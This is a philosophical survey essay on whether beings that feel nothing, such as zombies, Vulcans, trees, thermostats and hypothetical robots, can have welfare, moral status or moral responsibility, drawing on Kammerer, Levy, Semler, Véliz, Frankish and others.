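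Veit also accepts that a welfare subject might never wake. He imagines scientists who print an exact copy of a human, keep it frozen and destroy it five years later. He finds it obvious that the copy was a welfare subject whose welfare stayed at zero, though many people will find this less obvious.

His objection about plants is more serious. Health is plausibly one of the things that make a life better, and an oak can be healthy, so by the third premise an oak is a welfare subject. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that growing is in some sense good for a plant but deny that plants have wellbeing. They could deny that health itself makes a life better, on the grounds that it is only a means to other goods. Anyone who thinks it does must either accept that an oak is a welfare subject or restrict the third premise. Restricting it to conscious beings would exclude the oak.

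### Good for whom?

Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism*, argue that things can be good or bad only for conscious beings. Brains, computers and even simple machines evaluate things all the time without any feeling, and they ask why these evaluations should matter to the system that makes them. They add that a list of goods may apply only to conscious beings. Someone can believe that achievement is good for people but not for everything that can achieve something.

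Veit and Browning are right that a list of goods does not, on its own, establish who can benefit from them. But they still need a reason to restrict the goods to conscious beings. They say that subjective valuing gives an evaluation its moral importance, which is the claim in dispute. They would answer that the burden of proof lies with their opponents, since they think nobody has given a plausible argument that unfelt states matter.

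In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl (2025) tries to identify what consciousness contributes, and rejects two common explanations of why it confers moral status. He uses "sentience" to mean consciousness in general.

One explanation is that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it. Van der Deijl imagines Constanze, whose illness leaves her conscious but makes the total value of her experiences to her exactly zero. He also imagines Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences cancel out. Consciousness is not valuable on balance to either of them. Yet withholding an easy cure from Constanze would clearly wrong her.

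The other explanation is that consciousness gives a being the capacity for welfare. But capacities can be more or less remote, as an acorn's capacity to grow leaves is much more remote than a tree's. If moral status required an immediate capacity for good or bad experiences, Constanze would lose hers. If a remote capacity were enough, a frozen embryo would have moral status, and consciousness would not be necessary.

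Van der Deijl argues against basing moral status on having the brain parts that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant. In his example, a patient named El must stay awake during an operation. Doctors can either silence those parts of her brain with a drug or remove them and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way, so it would be strange if only removing them deprived her of moral status.

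Van der Deijl proposes that a conscious being always has a *level* of welfare, even if that level is zero. Having zero welfare differs from having no level of welfare, just as having an empty bank account differs from having no account. Suppose you could either give good experiences to a conscious being that has never had good or bad ones, or install a module that would make a robot conscious and give it good experiences. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the conscious being, while choosing the conscious being would not be unfair to anyone, because the robot is not yet conscious.

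Van der Deijl wants to find the best version of sentientism rather than convert its opponents, and his proposal does explain why Constanze matters. But does the zombie scientist have a level of welfare? Van der Deijl says that because there is nothing it is like to be the robot, there is nothing to say about how good it is to be the robot. The question "How good is it to be her?" has no answer if it means how the scientist's life feels from the inside. But it could also mean how well her life is going, and a desire theorist can answer that it is going better if the vaccine works. This second reading is easy to overlook in the robot's case because van der Deijl gives the robot no projects.

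Levy's complaint about question-begging applies here too. He illustrates it with an example from Gwen Bradford, a philosopher of welfare, about a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but cannot find out whether they do. Bradford says the prisoner would be much better off if he were experientially aware that they were flourishing. Levy points out that this compares a man who has the information with a man who lacks it. A fairer test would compare two prisoners who both read a letter from home, one of whom feels nothing.

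Levy is also wary of a thought experiment that Uriah Kriegel adapted from Siewert. God offers you a life in which you achieve everything you want but lose all experience. Kriegel says he would be indifferent between this and being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suspects that such reactions vary with culture. The Greeks of Homer's time prized glory so highly that they might have accepted the offer for their own sakes. This is speculation, since we can't ask them, but it is a fair reason not to rest the whole case on Kriegel's reaction. Takahashi (2026) also finds too little reason to accept the requirement in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*.

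### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* also considers zombies, but starts from the philosophical Vulcan, who is conscious but never feels good or bad. If you think the Vulcan matters, what explains why it does?

The number and variety of the Vulcan's experiences can't be enough, he argues, because each is neutral, and it is unclear why having more neutral experiences should be worth anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that the Vulcan has a special status because it consciously registers whether its interests are advancing. But a zombie can register this too, without being conscious, so we would need to know what registering it consciously adds.

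Shepherd thinks the best explanation is that consciousness puts the Vulcan in direct contact with valuable things. But many philosophers who believe in such contact think it extends only to a person's own experiences. A Vulcan knows about a friend's kindness or a working vaccine in the ordinary way, which a zombie can do too. A zombie asked why it watched sunsets could reply that they are beautiful and take its mind off its mundane concerns.

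Shepherd is therefore very tempted to say that any being that knows what is valuable, and plans accordingly, deserves a chance to carry out its plans. He notes that this might be true even if zombies have no welfare. In that case a being could have moral status without being a welfare subject, and the dispute about welfare would not settle which beings count morally.

Roelofs, who thinks Vulcans count morally but zombies don't, objects that empathy with a zombie is always mistaken because zombies claim to feel things they don't. Shepherd responds by imagining a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks us only to respect its plans. He can find no good reason why we would owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to this being.

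Smithies would reject the argument at an earlier step. He thinks a rational belief must be able to survive critical reflection, which requires introspection, which in turn requires consciousness, so a zombie could not know that anything was valuable. Shepherd replies that people seem to draw rational inferences unconsciously, and that something without experience could perform the function of introspection. Anyone who never thought the Vulcan mattered can also reject the argument's first step. Shepherd himself says that none of the competing views compels unwavering support.

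Levy arrives at similar properties by comparing species. If consciousness is what makes it wrong to sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, as some philosophers hold, then it would seem wrong to trap a few mice to protect grain that many people depend on, since mice are almost certainly conscious too. It may not help to say that humans have richer experiences. Levy points out that mantis shrimps have 12 to 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell for colour vision, compared with three in humans, and for all we know their visual experience is richer than ours. He concludes that we should look to abilities such as complex thought, which beings without consciousness might also have.

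This is a good objection to the view that experience alone determines *how much* a being matters, at least for people who think humans matter more than mice. But it doesn't show that a being can matter without experience. Levy's mice pose no problem for a view Shepherd describes in an earlier paper, *Non-human moral status*, on which consciousness is necessary for any moral status and cognitive sophistication helps determine the level. On that view, a bonobo would rank above a snail if both were conscious, and a zombie would have no moral status.

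### The thermostat problem

If welfare does not require feeling, we need some other minimum condition for it. The environmental philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that being alive is enough to deserve moral consideration. A tree needs light and water, and people can harm it by depriving it of them. He suggested that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals stay alive, which makes it odd to think that only those feelings matter and not the life they help sustain.

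Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), called each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning a system whose activities tend towards its own survival, growth and reproduction. On this view, stripping the bark from an oak is bad for the oak, even though the oak does not care. Taylor treated whether we owe the oak anything as a separate question. Levy also grants that a plant can flourish or wither, but says it has no welfare *for itself*.

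The zombie scientist is physically just like a human, so she is alive and passes Goodpaster's test. But she passes for the same reason as the oak. Burning her notes would not harm her as a living thing, and a metal scientist with the same projects would fail the test. So under a criterion based on life, the zombie counts morally, as her defenders want, but not because of her projects.

Basing welfare on goals risks attributing it to too many things. A thermostat has one state that tracks the temperature of a room and another that sets a target, and it turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the target. On the simplest version of the standard account of desire, a thermostat set to 20 degrees comes close to wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. Opening a window on a cold day would then be bad for the thermostat, which is absurd.

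The origin of a goal doesn't seem to determine whether failing at it is bad for the one who has it. Taylor excluded ordinary machines because their goals come from their makers, but a woman who became a doctor because her parents drilled the ambition into her can still be harmed if she fails.

Dennett's test is whether describing something as having beliefs and desires explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. A thermostat fails because a bending strip of metal explains everything it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this test and doubt that even earthworms pass it. The test sorts these cases well, but it is an odd basis for deciding what has welfare. A neuroscientist with enough time might explain everything you do without mentioning your desires, and you could still be harmed just as easily.

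A more principled approach is to ask which desires make a life better when they come true. Mogensen quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said he hadn't wanted to accept some of his opponents' demands but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. Bush wanted to accept them in the sense that he was motivated to, but he had no enthusiasm for it. Mogensen agrees with other desire theorists that only enthusiastic desires contribute to welfare. This explains why someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness makes a sacrifice, even though she does what she is most motivated to do.

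Mogensen thinks that enthusiasm of this kind involves a disposition to have emotions or similar states, which a thermostat lacks. He also argues that such states can occur without consciousness. Levy describes a possible example in people who cannot recognise faces. Some of them still respond emotionally to familiar faces but can't use the response to tell who is who, which suggests that they are not aware of it. If Mogensen is right, the zombie scientist may qualify, while the thermostat and presumably the tree do not. Veit and Browning could reply that an unfelt emotion matters no more to the being that has it than any other unfelt evaluation.

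A different requirement is a more demanding kind of agency. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists such agency among the possible grounds for welfare without experience, along with the abilities to reflect and to assess oneself rationally. The table compares the conditions, assuming that trees feel nothing.

| Condition for welfare | Zombie scientist | Tree | Thermostat |
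|---|---|---|---|
| Can feel good or bad | No | No | No |
| Is alive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a goal in the loosest sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is better explained by beliefs and desires | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Has emotions about its goals, felt or not | Yes, if emotions can be unfelt | No | No |
| Reflects on its goals and ranks them | Yes | No | No |

The ability to reflect on goals seems the most promising of these ways to include the scientist and exclude the thermostat. If a room is colder than a thermostat's setting, you can remove the mismatch by heating the room or turning down the dial, and nothing about the thermostat makes one better than the other. The scientist, however, would refuse a drug that made her stop caring about cattle. She has a view about which of her goals are worth having, and she has given up some for the sake of others. We can therefore say that the fire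 set back her life as a whole, and not merely that one of her internal settings no longer matched the world.

Shepherd's question about heaps of neutral experiences also applies to unfelt goals. If one such goal is worth nothing to a thermostat, why should many be worth something to a zombie? The zombie's defender can answer that value depends on how the goals are organised, because a being that ranks its goals can be worse off overall. A sentientist can accept this and still say that the organisation determines only what would be good for the zombie if anything could be.

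## If the mind is physical, can experience carry this moral weight?

So far, both sides have treated experience as something definite that a being either has or lacks, and have disagreed about how much it matters. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer starts from what experience is, and argues that if the mind is wholly physical, experience probably can't have the moral importance that most philosophers give it.

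He challenges the claim that experience makes a stark moral difference, so that a felt pain matters far more than the most similar unfelt state, and a being that feels matters far more than its most similar unfeeling counterpart. He calls a property that could sort beings this sharply a normative "magic bullet", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

The argument depends on materialism, also called physicalism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary material processes. Kammerer assumes materialism because materialist approaches to the mind have been so successful, and he invites anyone who disagrees to ask what would follow if it were true. Dualists, who think experience is something beyond those processes, can say that experience is exactly as it seems, and they escape both of his main arguments.

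### Two options for a materialist

Experience doesn't seem to be a physical process. When you bite your tongue, the pain seems simple, private and immediately known to you, and no description of nerve cells seems to capture it. A materialist can respond in two ways.

One is illusionism, which says that this simple, private quality doesn't exist. On this view, the brain monitors its own activity and produces a simplified picture of it, which we mistake for a direct view of our inner life. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) repeats Dennett's comparison with a computer display, where dragging a file into a folder is a useful way to control the machine even though there is no little folder inside it.

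The other response is that experience exists and is some process in the brain. When we introspect, or look inward at our own minds, experience seems simple and immediately known. A brain process is neither, so if this response is right, introspection must be partly wrong about experience.

If illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness can't give anything moral status, since nothing is phenomenally conscious. An illusionist could still say that moral status comes from the real process we mistake for phenomenal consciousness. Kammerer thinks his two arguments count against this view as well, so it makes little difference which option a materialist chooses.

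### Is a crow conscious?

The argument from indeterminacy goes as follows:

1. If materialism is true, then for many animals there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
2. If consciousness determines moral status, there is then no fact about whether those animals have it.
3. Moral status can't be unsettled for so many animals.

So if materialism is true, consciousness does not determine moral status.

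The first premise is surprising, and Birch (2022) gives the clearest case for it. Suppose scientists agree that a human mental state is conscious when its information is available throughout the brain, for example to memory, planning and speech. In humans, this closely involves the neocortex, which evolved after mammals split from other lineages. Birds have no neocortex, but a crow might spread information around its brain in the same way using different tissue. Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who helped develop this theory, would not be surprised if many birds and fish did so.

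Whether the crow consciously feels pain when it injures its wing depends on whether "conscious" refers to the function, which the crow has, or to the mammalian mechanism, which it lacks. People learn what consciousness is by attending to their own experiences, and in humans the function and the mechanism always occur together, so our use of the concept doesn't favour either one. Mapping every cell in the crow's brain would not settle the question, because no fact about the crow is missing and we would still have to decide how to use the word.

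Carruthers compares this to a man who calls certain districts "that sort of neighbourhood". Where he lives, such districts have both little poverty and few guns. In a country where these don't go together, we could show him some streets and see which ones he called that. To settle the crow's case in the same way, somebody would have to feel the crow's state from the inside and then judge whether it was conscious. Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what that person would say.

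Birch supports the third premise by looking for a rule for treating such animals. We could let people decide for themselves, provided they were consistent, but then the treatment of most of the animal kingdom would depend on an arbitrary choice. We could treat every unsettled case as conscious, but then we would have no reason to rescue a definitely conscious animal from torture before an unsettled one. Or we could give priority to the definite cases, but this would favour mammals just because their brains are built like ours. Birch imagines birds that evolve to be as reflective as humans and could use the same rule to put birds ahead of humans.

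### Two forms of physicalism

Dung replies that the first premise follows only from type-B physicalism. On this view, consciousness is physical, but you could know every physical fact about a creature and still be unable to work out whether it was conscious. Zombies are therefore conceivable, though impossible. Type-B physicalists think this gap is in our concepts, not in the world. But if we can learn so little from our concept of consciousness about the physical process it refers to, we can't use that concept to determine whether the process is the function or the mechanism.

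Type-A physicalists say there is no such gap. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out which creatures were conscious, just as they could work out which were alive. On this view, our concept of consciousness has more content. It might include the belief that people who report seeing an object are usually conscious of it, or that a machine that looks up all its responses in a giant table is not conscious. Dung thinks such beliefs could single out one process, just as "the clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C" singles out H₂O.

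Kammerer (2024) argues in *Sentientism still under threat* that shared beliefs about consciousness don't settle whether it depends on a brain's physical mechanism or its function. Many people think a nation whose citizens passed messages in the pattern of a brain would not be conscious, which favours the mechanism. But many also think you would remain conscious if surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with silicon parts that did the same job, which favours the function.

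Thinking of consciousness as one definite thing also doesn't ensure that the word refers to one definite thing. Suppose that identical twins, Elias and Ernest, both introduce themselves to you as Bob, and you never see them together. You would be sure that Bob was one person, but your certainty wouldn't make "Bob" the name of Ernest rather than Elias.

Kammerer seems to have the stronger argument here. If our shared concept were rich enough to settle the crow's case, philosophers would probably disagree less about which creatures are conscious. Dung also argues that we should give up type-B physicalism because it conflicts with two claims that are harder to abandon: that consciousness matters morally and that moral status is mostly settled. Birch warns that rejecting a theory of mind merely because its consequences are bleak would be wishful thinking, although Dung can answer that well-supported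 moral beliefs are evidence too.

Dung also replies that everyone has to accept some borderline cases. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no duty to give a million. One extra cent seems unlikely to turn a definite duty into no duty at all, so for some amounts there may be no fact about whether you ought to give them. Similarly, if moral status were based on preferences or rationality, some creatures would be borderline cases of having them.

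This is a good defence of a little vagueness, but the crow poses a different problem. A man with thinning hair is halfway to having a single property, baldness, whereas the crow may have the function completely without having any of the mechanism. The same could be true of most birds, fish and insects.

It might be better to ask directly whether the function or the mechanism matters morally. If the crow's state makes it guard its wing, avoid the place where it got hurt and want relief, it is hard to see why the lack of a neocortex should make the state matter less. But anyone who answers this way no longer relies on consciousness as such to decide what matters, and has moved towards Levy's view that a being may count because of its functional properties.

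### Could introspection be wrong about pain?

Kammerer's other argument would apply even if scientists found a single process that was definitely present or absent in every animal:

1. The main reason to think that experience has special moral importance is that introspection seems to show this beyond doubt.
2. If materialism is true, introspection misleads us about what experience is.
3. If introspection misleads us about what experience is, we should not have exceptional trust in what it seems to show about the value of experience.

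So if materialism is true, our main reason for giving experience special moral importance is much weaker than it seemed.

On this argument, our belief in the special value of experience is no more secure than other moral impressions, which have often been wrong. Kammerer mentions the ancient Greeks, most of whom seem to have seen nothing intrinsically bad about slavery, and Kant, who thought masturbation was very bad in itself. The argument doesn't show that pain is harmless or that experience is worthless.

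Sentientists usually argue from interests and from comparisons between imagined cases, as well as from introspection. But Kammerer thinks our judgements about these cases use concepts of experience that we get from introspection, which would make the judgements suspect too.

Dung rejects the third premise. Introspection is clearly reliable about some things, such as whether you are in pain or seeing a red tomato. All the mistakes that materialists attribute to introspection make consciousness seem non-physical. But when your foot hurts, you judge roughly that *this*, whatever it is, is bad. That judgement doesn't depend on what pain is made of, so learning that pain is a brain process gives you no reason to withdraw it.

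Kammerer replies that the value of experience seemed beyond doubt, not just probable, and that such confidence is fragile. Finding one error in the Bible should shake someone who thought every word was infallible, but it should hardly trouble someone who thought the book contained some historical truth. He also says that the badness of pain seemed so certain because we seemed to know our experiences directly, which according to materialists is one of the things introspection gets wrong.

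Kammerer's remaining answer is that Dung defends too weak a claim. Dung's weak sentientism is only the claim that consciousness is sometimes morally relevant. Kammerer attacks what he calls distinctive sentientism, the view that felt states have a moral importance that similar unfelt states lack. Men have rights, but it doesn't follow that they have rights that women lack. Similarly, felt pain could be bad without being worse than its nearest unfelt counterpart. To support distinctive sentientism, introspection would have to show that experience is special. Kammerer thinks that judgement is more like the mistaken judgement that experience is non-physical than like the reliable judgement that you are in pain.

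Dung's account of "this is bad" is convincing, and most people will remain more certain that agony is bad than of any theory about introspection. Attending to a pain lets you find that it is bad, but Kammerer is right that this doesn't establish the comparison with unfelt states, since you can't attend to those and find that they aren't bad.

### How an illusionist can care about suffering

Galen Strawson, a philosopher who thinks illusionism denies the obvious, says that if it were true, nobody would ever have suffered, even from torture or famine. Frankish thinks this confuses denying a thing with denying a theory about it. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. If someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he strongly dislikes and calls pain. He denies only that this state has an irreducibly private quality.

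Frankish thinks pain is bad because of how it affects us. Severe pain seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts, makes us anxious and helpless, and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. An illusionist can describe these effects in terms of what they do and still think they are bad in themselves, not merely for what they lead to.

Frankish tests this on an example from Kammerer's earlier work. Every night a man called Piotr wakes in excruciating pain, cannot move for an hour, then falls asleep again and forgets it completely. His zombie twin goes through the same physical and functional states. Most people think Piotr's nights are worse. Frankish suspects that we imagine Piotr by remembering our own worst pain, and imagine his twin by picturing a crude diagram with a few labels such as "desire" and "judgement". If illusionism is true, the pain we remember was a functional state, and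 the twin is in the same kind of state.

He also considers the opposite case, in which Piotr has only the private quality of pain, without being tense or frightened, wanting relief or even believing that he is in pain. Frankish can't really imagine this, and he doesn't think it would be worse than having all of those reactions without the private quality. This suggests that much of what we find terrible about pain is what it does to the person who has it. It doesn't show that the private quality adds nothing, and someone who rejects illusionism will say that the twin's reactions are bad only if they feel like something.

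Veit and Browning point out that illusionism doesn't refute sentientism, since illusionists accept that consciousness and suffering exist. It does change what the sentientist means by "conscious". On Frankish's view, the zombie scientist would count morally because she would be in the same states as we are, including suffering. Materialists who think experience is a real brain process hold that she couldn't exist. Neither view gives a reason to think a being without anything like suffering matters.

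Kammerer's arguments therefore weaken the case that only conscious beings matter morally, but they don't show that any other beings do. They are most damaging to the position of materialists who are certain that there is a sharp moral line between beings with experience and those without it. They are less of a problem for Chalmers, because he has long argued against materialism and doesn't think it is obvious that moral status requires consciousness. In a review of recent books by Birch and Jeff Sebo, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we know neither what consciousness is nor what its ethical implications are.

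### What would replace sentience?

Kammerer thinks that ethics doesn't have to be based on sentience. It could be based on desires instead, in which case an animal's pain would be bad because the animal wants it to stop, not because of how it feels. We can define a desire by what it does, so he thinks there can be a fact about whether a crow has one, even if there is no fact about whether the crow is conscious. Scientists can also use ordinary methods to study what animals want. Another possibility he mentions is a Kantian ethics based on reasons.

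Kammerer warns against replacing consciousness with desire, or anything else, as the single test for whether a creature matters morally. Even if we could define desire precisely enough to say whether each creature has it, a single dividing line would ignore most of the differences that psychology and biology reveal. On some views, bacteria value things in a very basic way, since they can detect conditions and respond to them as good or bad. At the other extreme, a person can want something to flourish in its own way and also want to go on wanting this. Kammerer thinks things can matter to a creature in many ways and to many degrees, and that our moral concepts should leave room for more distinctions as we learn about different minds.

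Frankish also rejects a single line, but he keeps the word "consciousness". He suggests describing what each species can detect and how it responds, and then asking "How should we care about this creature?" instead of whether we should care at all. For the crow, researchers would study how an injury affects its attention, memory and choices, without first deciding whether it was conscious. Frankish accepts that such research would not tell us how to weigh the crow's suffering against human interests.

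Carruthers, who also rejects sentience as a dividing line, says that people who believe they must protect animals can carry on as before. Kammerer disagrees, because many of them base that belief partly on how bad their own pain feels, and he has called that evidence into question. His own proposal faces the same difficulty. He says that something starts to matter to a creature when the creature desires it, and that sophisticated caring matters more than the most basic desires. These claims are plausible, but perhaps partly because we know how it feels to care about something and lose it.

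## Can a being that feels nothing be responsible for what it does?

Suppose the machinist had worked for a zombie, who promised him a pension for life, paid it for three years and then stopped because he wanted the money for a boat. The machinist wants to know whether he can blame his employer. Theories of welfare and moral status address a different question, which is what other people would owe the employer.

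Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gave an account of blame that many philosophers still start from. Philosophers had been arguing about whether anyone deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything we do, and Strawson thought they could easily forget what dealing with other people is like. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way, because you care about what the action shows about his attitude to you. Similarly, you are grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose selfish plan happened to benefit you.

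When you resent or thank someone, you hold him answerable for the regard he shows you. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, contrasts this participant attitude with what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which you see a person as someone to treat, manage or take precautions against.

Two kinds of plea can weaken resentment. If the man who stepped on your hand didn't see it, or somebody pushed him, he is still a person you could resent, but this injury doesn't show that he disregards you. If he is a small child or severely deluded, you stop making the ordinary demand for goodwill on him. The zombie employer has no plea of the first kind, since he remembered the promise, knew the machinist relied on it and had the money. But his lack of experience might exempt him from blame altogether, just as being a small child would.

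### Does blame have to hurt?

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, extends Strawson's account of responsibility to zombies, which Strawson didn't write about and would probably have denied we can conceive of. Madva argues that zombies can't be responsible. Resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes are partly feelings. He finds it absurd, and close to psychologically impossible, to blame someone wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that they can't feel anything in response. You could still tell a zombie "well done" to encourage it, but he doubts that this would be real praise. He also doesn't think a zombie would have the standing to resent anyone else.

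Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, likewise holds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. He thinks a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and that these abilities require consciousness too. He has also argued that a being must be conscious to deliberate.

Many people seem to share this view. In an experiment by Shepherd that Madva describes, participants tended to judge that humanoid machines that acted just like people would be responsible for behaving badly if they were conscious, but not if they felt nothing. Yet people also blame companies without thinking that the companies feel anything. Perhaps they are thinking of the people in the company, or perhaps the word "machine" suggests something that only follows instructions.

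Himma's point about shame is less decisive than it looks. If the employer were an ordinary man who died the day after he stopped the payments, the machinist could still blame him, although he would never feel it. A defender of Himma can say that the dead man was at least capable of shame while he lived. But blaming him would then be appropriate even though it causes him no shame, so we need some other reason why the capacity for shame should matter. Someone who writes a letter of complaint usually wants an explanation, an admission and the money, and a zombie could provide all three. The zombie employer is a suitable target if blaming him means demanding an answer, but not if it means demanding that he feel bad.

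### Building an agent that feels nothing

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks what a being needs to be answerable for what it does. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except conscious experience. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but argues that none of the four capacities she examines requires experience.

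Action is the least controversial case. On the standard theory, you act intentionally when your beliefs, desires and intentions cause what you do in the right way. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn brings her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. Having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder to separate from feeling. Semler's other character, Thea, may want a marker pen without feeling anything, but she wants it to write on a whiteboard, and she wants to write there to share what she knows. An objector can say that this chain must end in something she would enjoy. Semler replies that even if Thea would feel fulfilled at the end, it is unclear that this feeling is part of wanting the pen.

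Smithies would add that a desire with no connection to pleasure gives nobody a good reason to act. But blame doesn't require the wrongdoer to have had a good reason. The employer broke his promise in order to get a boat, and he did so intentionally whether or not a boat was worth wanting.

Moral agents also need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they don't yet have the concept of wrongness. Semler points out that someone could have the concept of sandpaper without ever having felt its roughness. Pain is a harder example, since the concept seems to be entirely about the feeling. Someone who had never felt pain would not know what it is like, but could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and that it changes how people behave. We already rely on this kind of knowledge when we think about other people's pain. Semler thinks it is enough for a moral agent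 to know what its obligations are.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. Semler reports that he compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she would miss some, such as why certain colours are calming, because these depend on how the colours look. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and even learn the neural explanation. It would also be odd to say she lacked the concept of red altogether.

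Rodogno's worry is perhaps most convincing about new cases. A man who had never found anything funny could memorise which jokes make people laugh, but we would not trust him to judge a new one. A robot with a list of wrongs might likewise misjudge a wrong that wasn't on its list. The zombie employer would not, because by definition he classifies new cases exactly as an ordinary person would, so if he still fails to grasp wrongness, the failure never shows in anything he says or does.

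### The pull of a reason

Semler's third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. In her example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice the injury, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different. Semler says he can do all of this without any particular feeling, since someone could tell him about the injury and he could then weigh it in his decision.

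Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being that feels nothing can't be responsible for what it does. Her "moral zombies" feel nothing but act as people do, for example by giving to charity or betraying their friends. She thinks an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel why the reason matters. If you ask a zombie to step off your foot because it is hurting you, the zombie does so. But Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason you gave.

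Her example is close to Strawson's trodden hand, but it seems to support Semler. The zombie moved because you said you were in pain, and it would have stayed where it was if you had said you were enjoying the pressure. It is hard to see what else it would have to do to respond to your reason, unless we assume that responding includes feeling something. Semler also notes that people sometimes do the right thing against their feelings. If we discovered that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

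Véliz has a stronger case against algorithms, her main subject. Programmers might tell a system never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but a good doctor sometimes makes a child cry by vaccinating her. Adding an exception for vaccines would not help with the next unexpected case. Semler replies that this problem comes from following a rulebook, not from lacking consciousness; a zombie does not follow a rulebook any more than we do.

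Véliz also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act without some passion. A being that felt nothing might know what was right and have no motivation to do it. Semler answers that if only feelings could motivate people, everyone would act for the sake of their own feelings, which most philosophers deny. That doesn't follow, because a man moved by pity may be trying to help a stranger, not to relieve his own pity. Semler's better answer is that if a desire is a state that leads to action, a zombie can want other people to do well and act on that desire. Semler adds that it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying them.

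### Understanding what you have done

Someone could follow moral rules correctly without understanding them, so Semler's last capacity is moral understanding. She uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to the pension, it says that the employer understands why he acted wrongly if he can:

- follow somebody else's explanation of why it was wrong to stop the payments
- explain this in his own words
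- work out that it was wrong from the fact that he had promised and the machinist relied on him
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a broken promise to look after a friend's dog
- give the right reason when told that stopping the payments was wrong
- give the right reason in the similar case.

None of these abilities obviously involves feeling, and the zombie has them all. Véliz thinks responsibility also requires some idea of what pleasure and pain are like. Without it, you might recite the reasons against hurting people and never see why they matter. She grants that you needn't have felt every kind of pain to understand it, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with someone in labour.

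Semler replies that small samples of feeling don't seem to explain moral understanding. Mel has been sad, but someone with severe depression could reasonably object if Mel claimed that her sadness lets her understand depression. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler acknowledges that everyone in her examples has felt something, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her claim that such a being is possible is therefore partly speculative, and she mostly wants to shift the burden of proof.

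The octopus example may even help Véliz, since people probably care about octopuses because they know from their own experience what it is to hurt. Still, the zombie's ignorance of what pain feels like doesn't seem enough to free it from blame. Someone who injures you can plead that he didn't know it would hurt. He would have a much weaker excuse if he knew you would scream, beg him to stop and limp for months, but didn't know what pain felt like. That ignorance might matter more when the wrong lies in a subtle hurt, and very little when an employer breaks a promise about money.

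### What psychopathy and autism can show

Philosophers cannot study a zombie, so they look for evidence in people whose emotions are atypical. Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate about right and wrong. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On the account she uses, autistic people have low cognitive but high affective empathy, and psychopaths have the reverse. She concluded that affective empathy is the kind moral agents need.

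Véliz uses psychopaths in a similar way. They can be very intelligent and report what others consider wrong, but they feel no guilt and have no moral convictions of their own. Levy has argued that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. He also thinks responsibility doesn't require felt experience, so he evidently doesn't believe the missing feeling explains why they fall short of full moral agency.

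Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who know what is wrong and do it anyway, or they may have trouble governing their own behaviour, which would make them less responsive to reasons of every kind. Véliz mentions evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, but this is a correlation among people who all feel some pain.

These cases also can't separate how an emotion feels from what it does. Someone who feels no guilt also lacks whatever guilt does in other people, such as keeping their attention on the harm and making them less likely to repeat it. A zombie has that part of guilt and lacks only the feeling. Madva notices the same difficulty with people who cannot feel pain. They have no experience of pain, but they also have no access to the information it would give them. So even if psychopaths aren't responsible for what they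 do, we can't infer that zombies aren't. (The descriptions of both groups are rough generalisations about people who vary a great deal.)

### Could a zombie apologise?

Levy gave the most direct argument for responsible zombies in his book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). In Madva's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness.
2. Zombies can do everything we can do.
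3. What we can do is enough to make us responsible.

Zombies can therefore be responsible, so responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness. Levy thinks it does require access consciousness, because an agent must be able to use information to decide what to do. He doubts that anyone is responsible for anything, because so much depends on luck, but his argument is about what responsibility would require.

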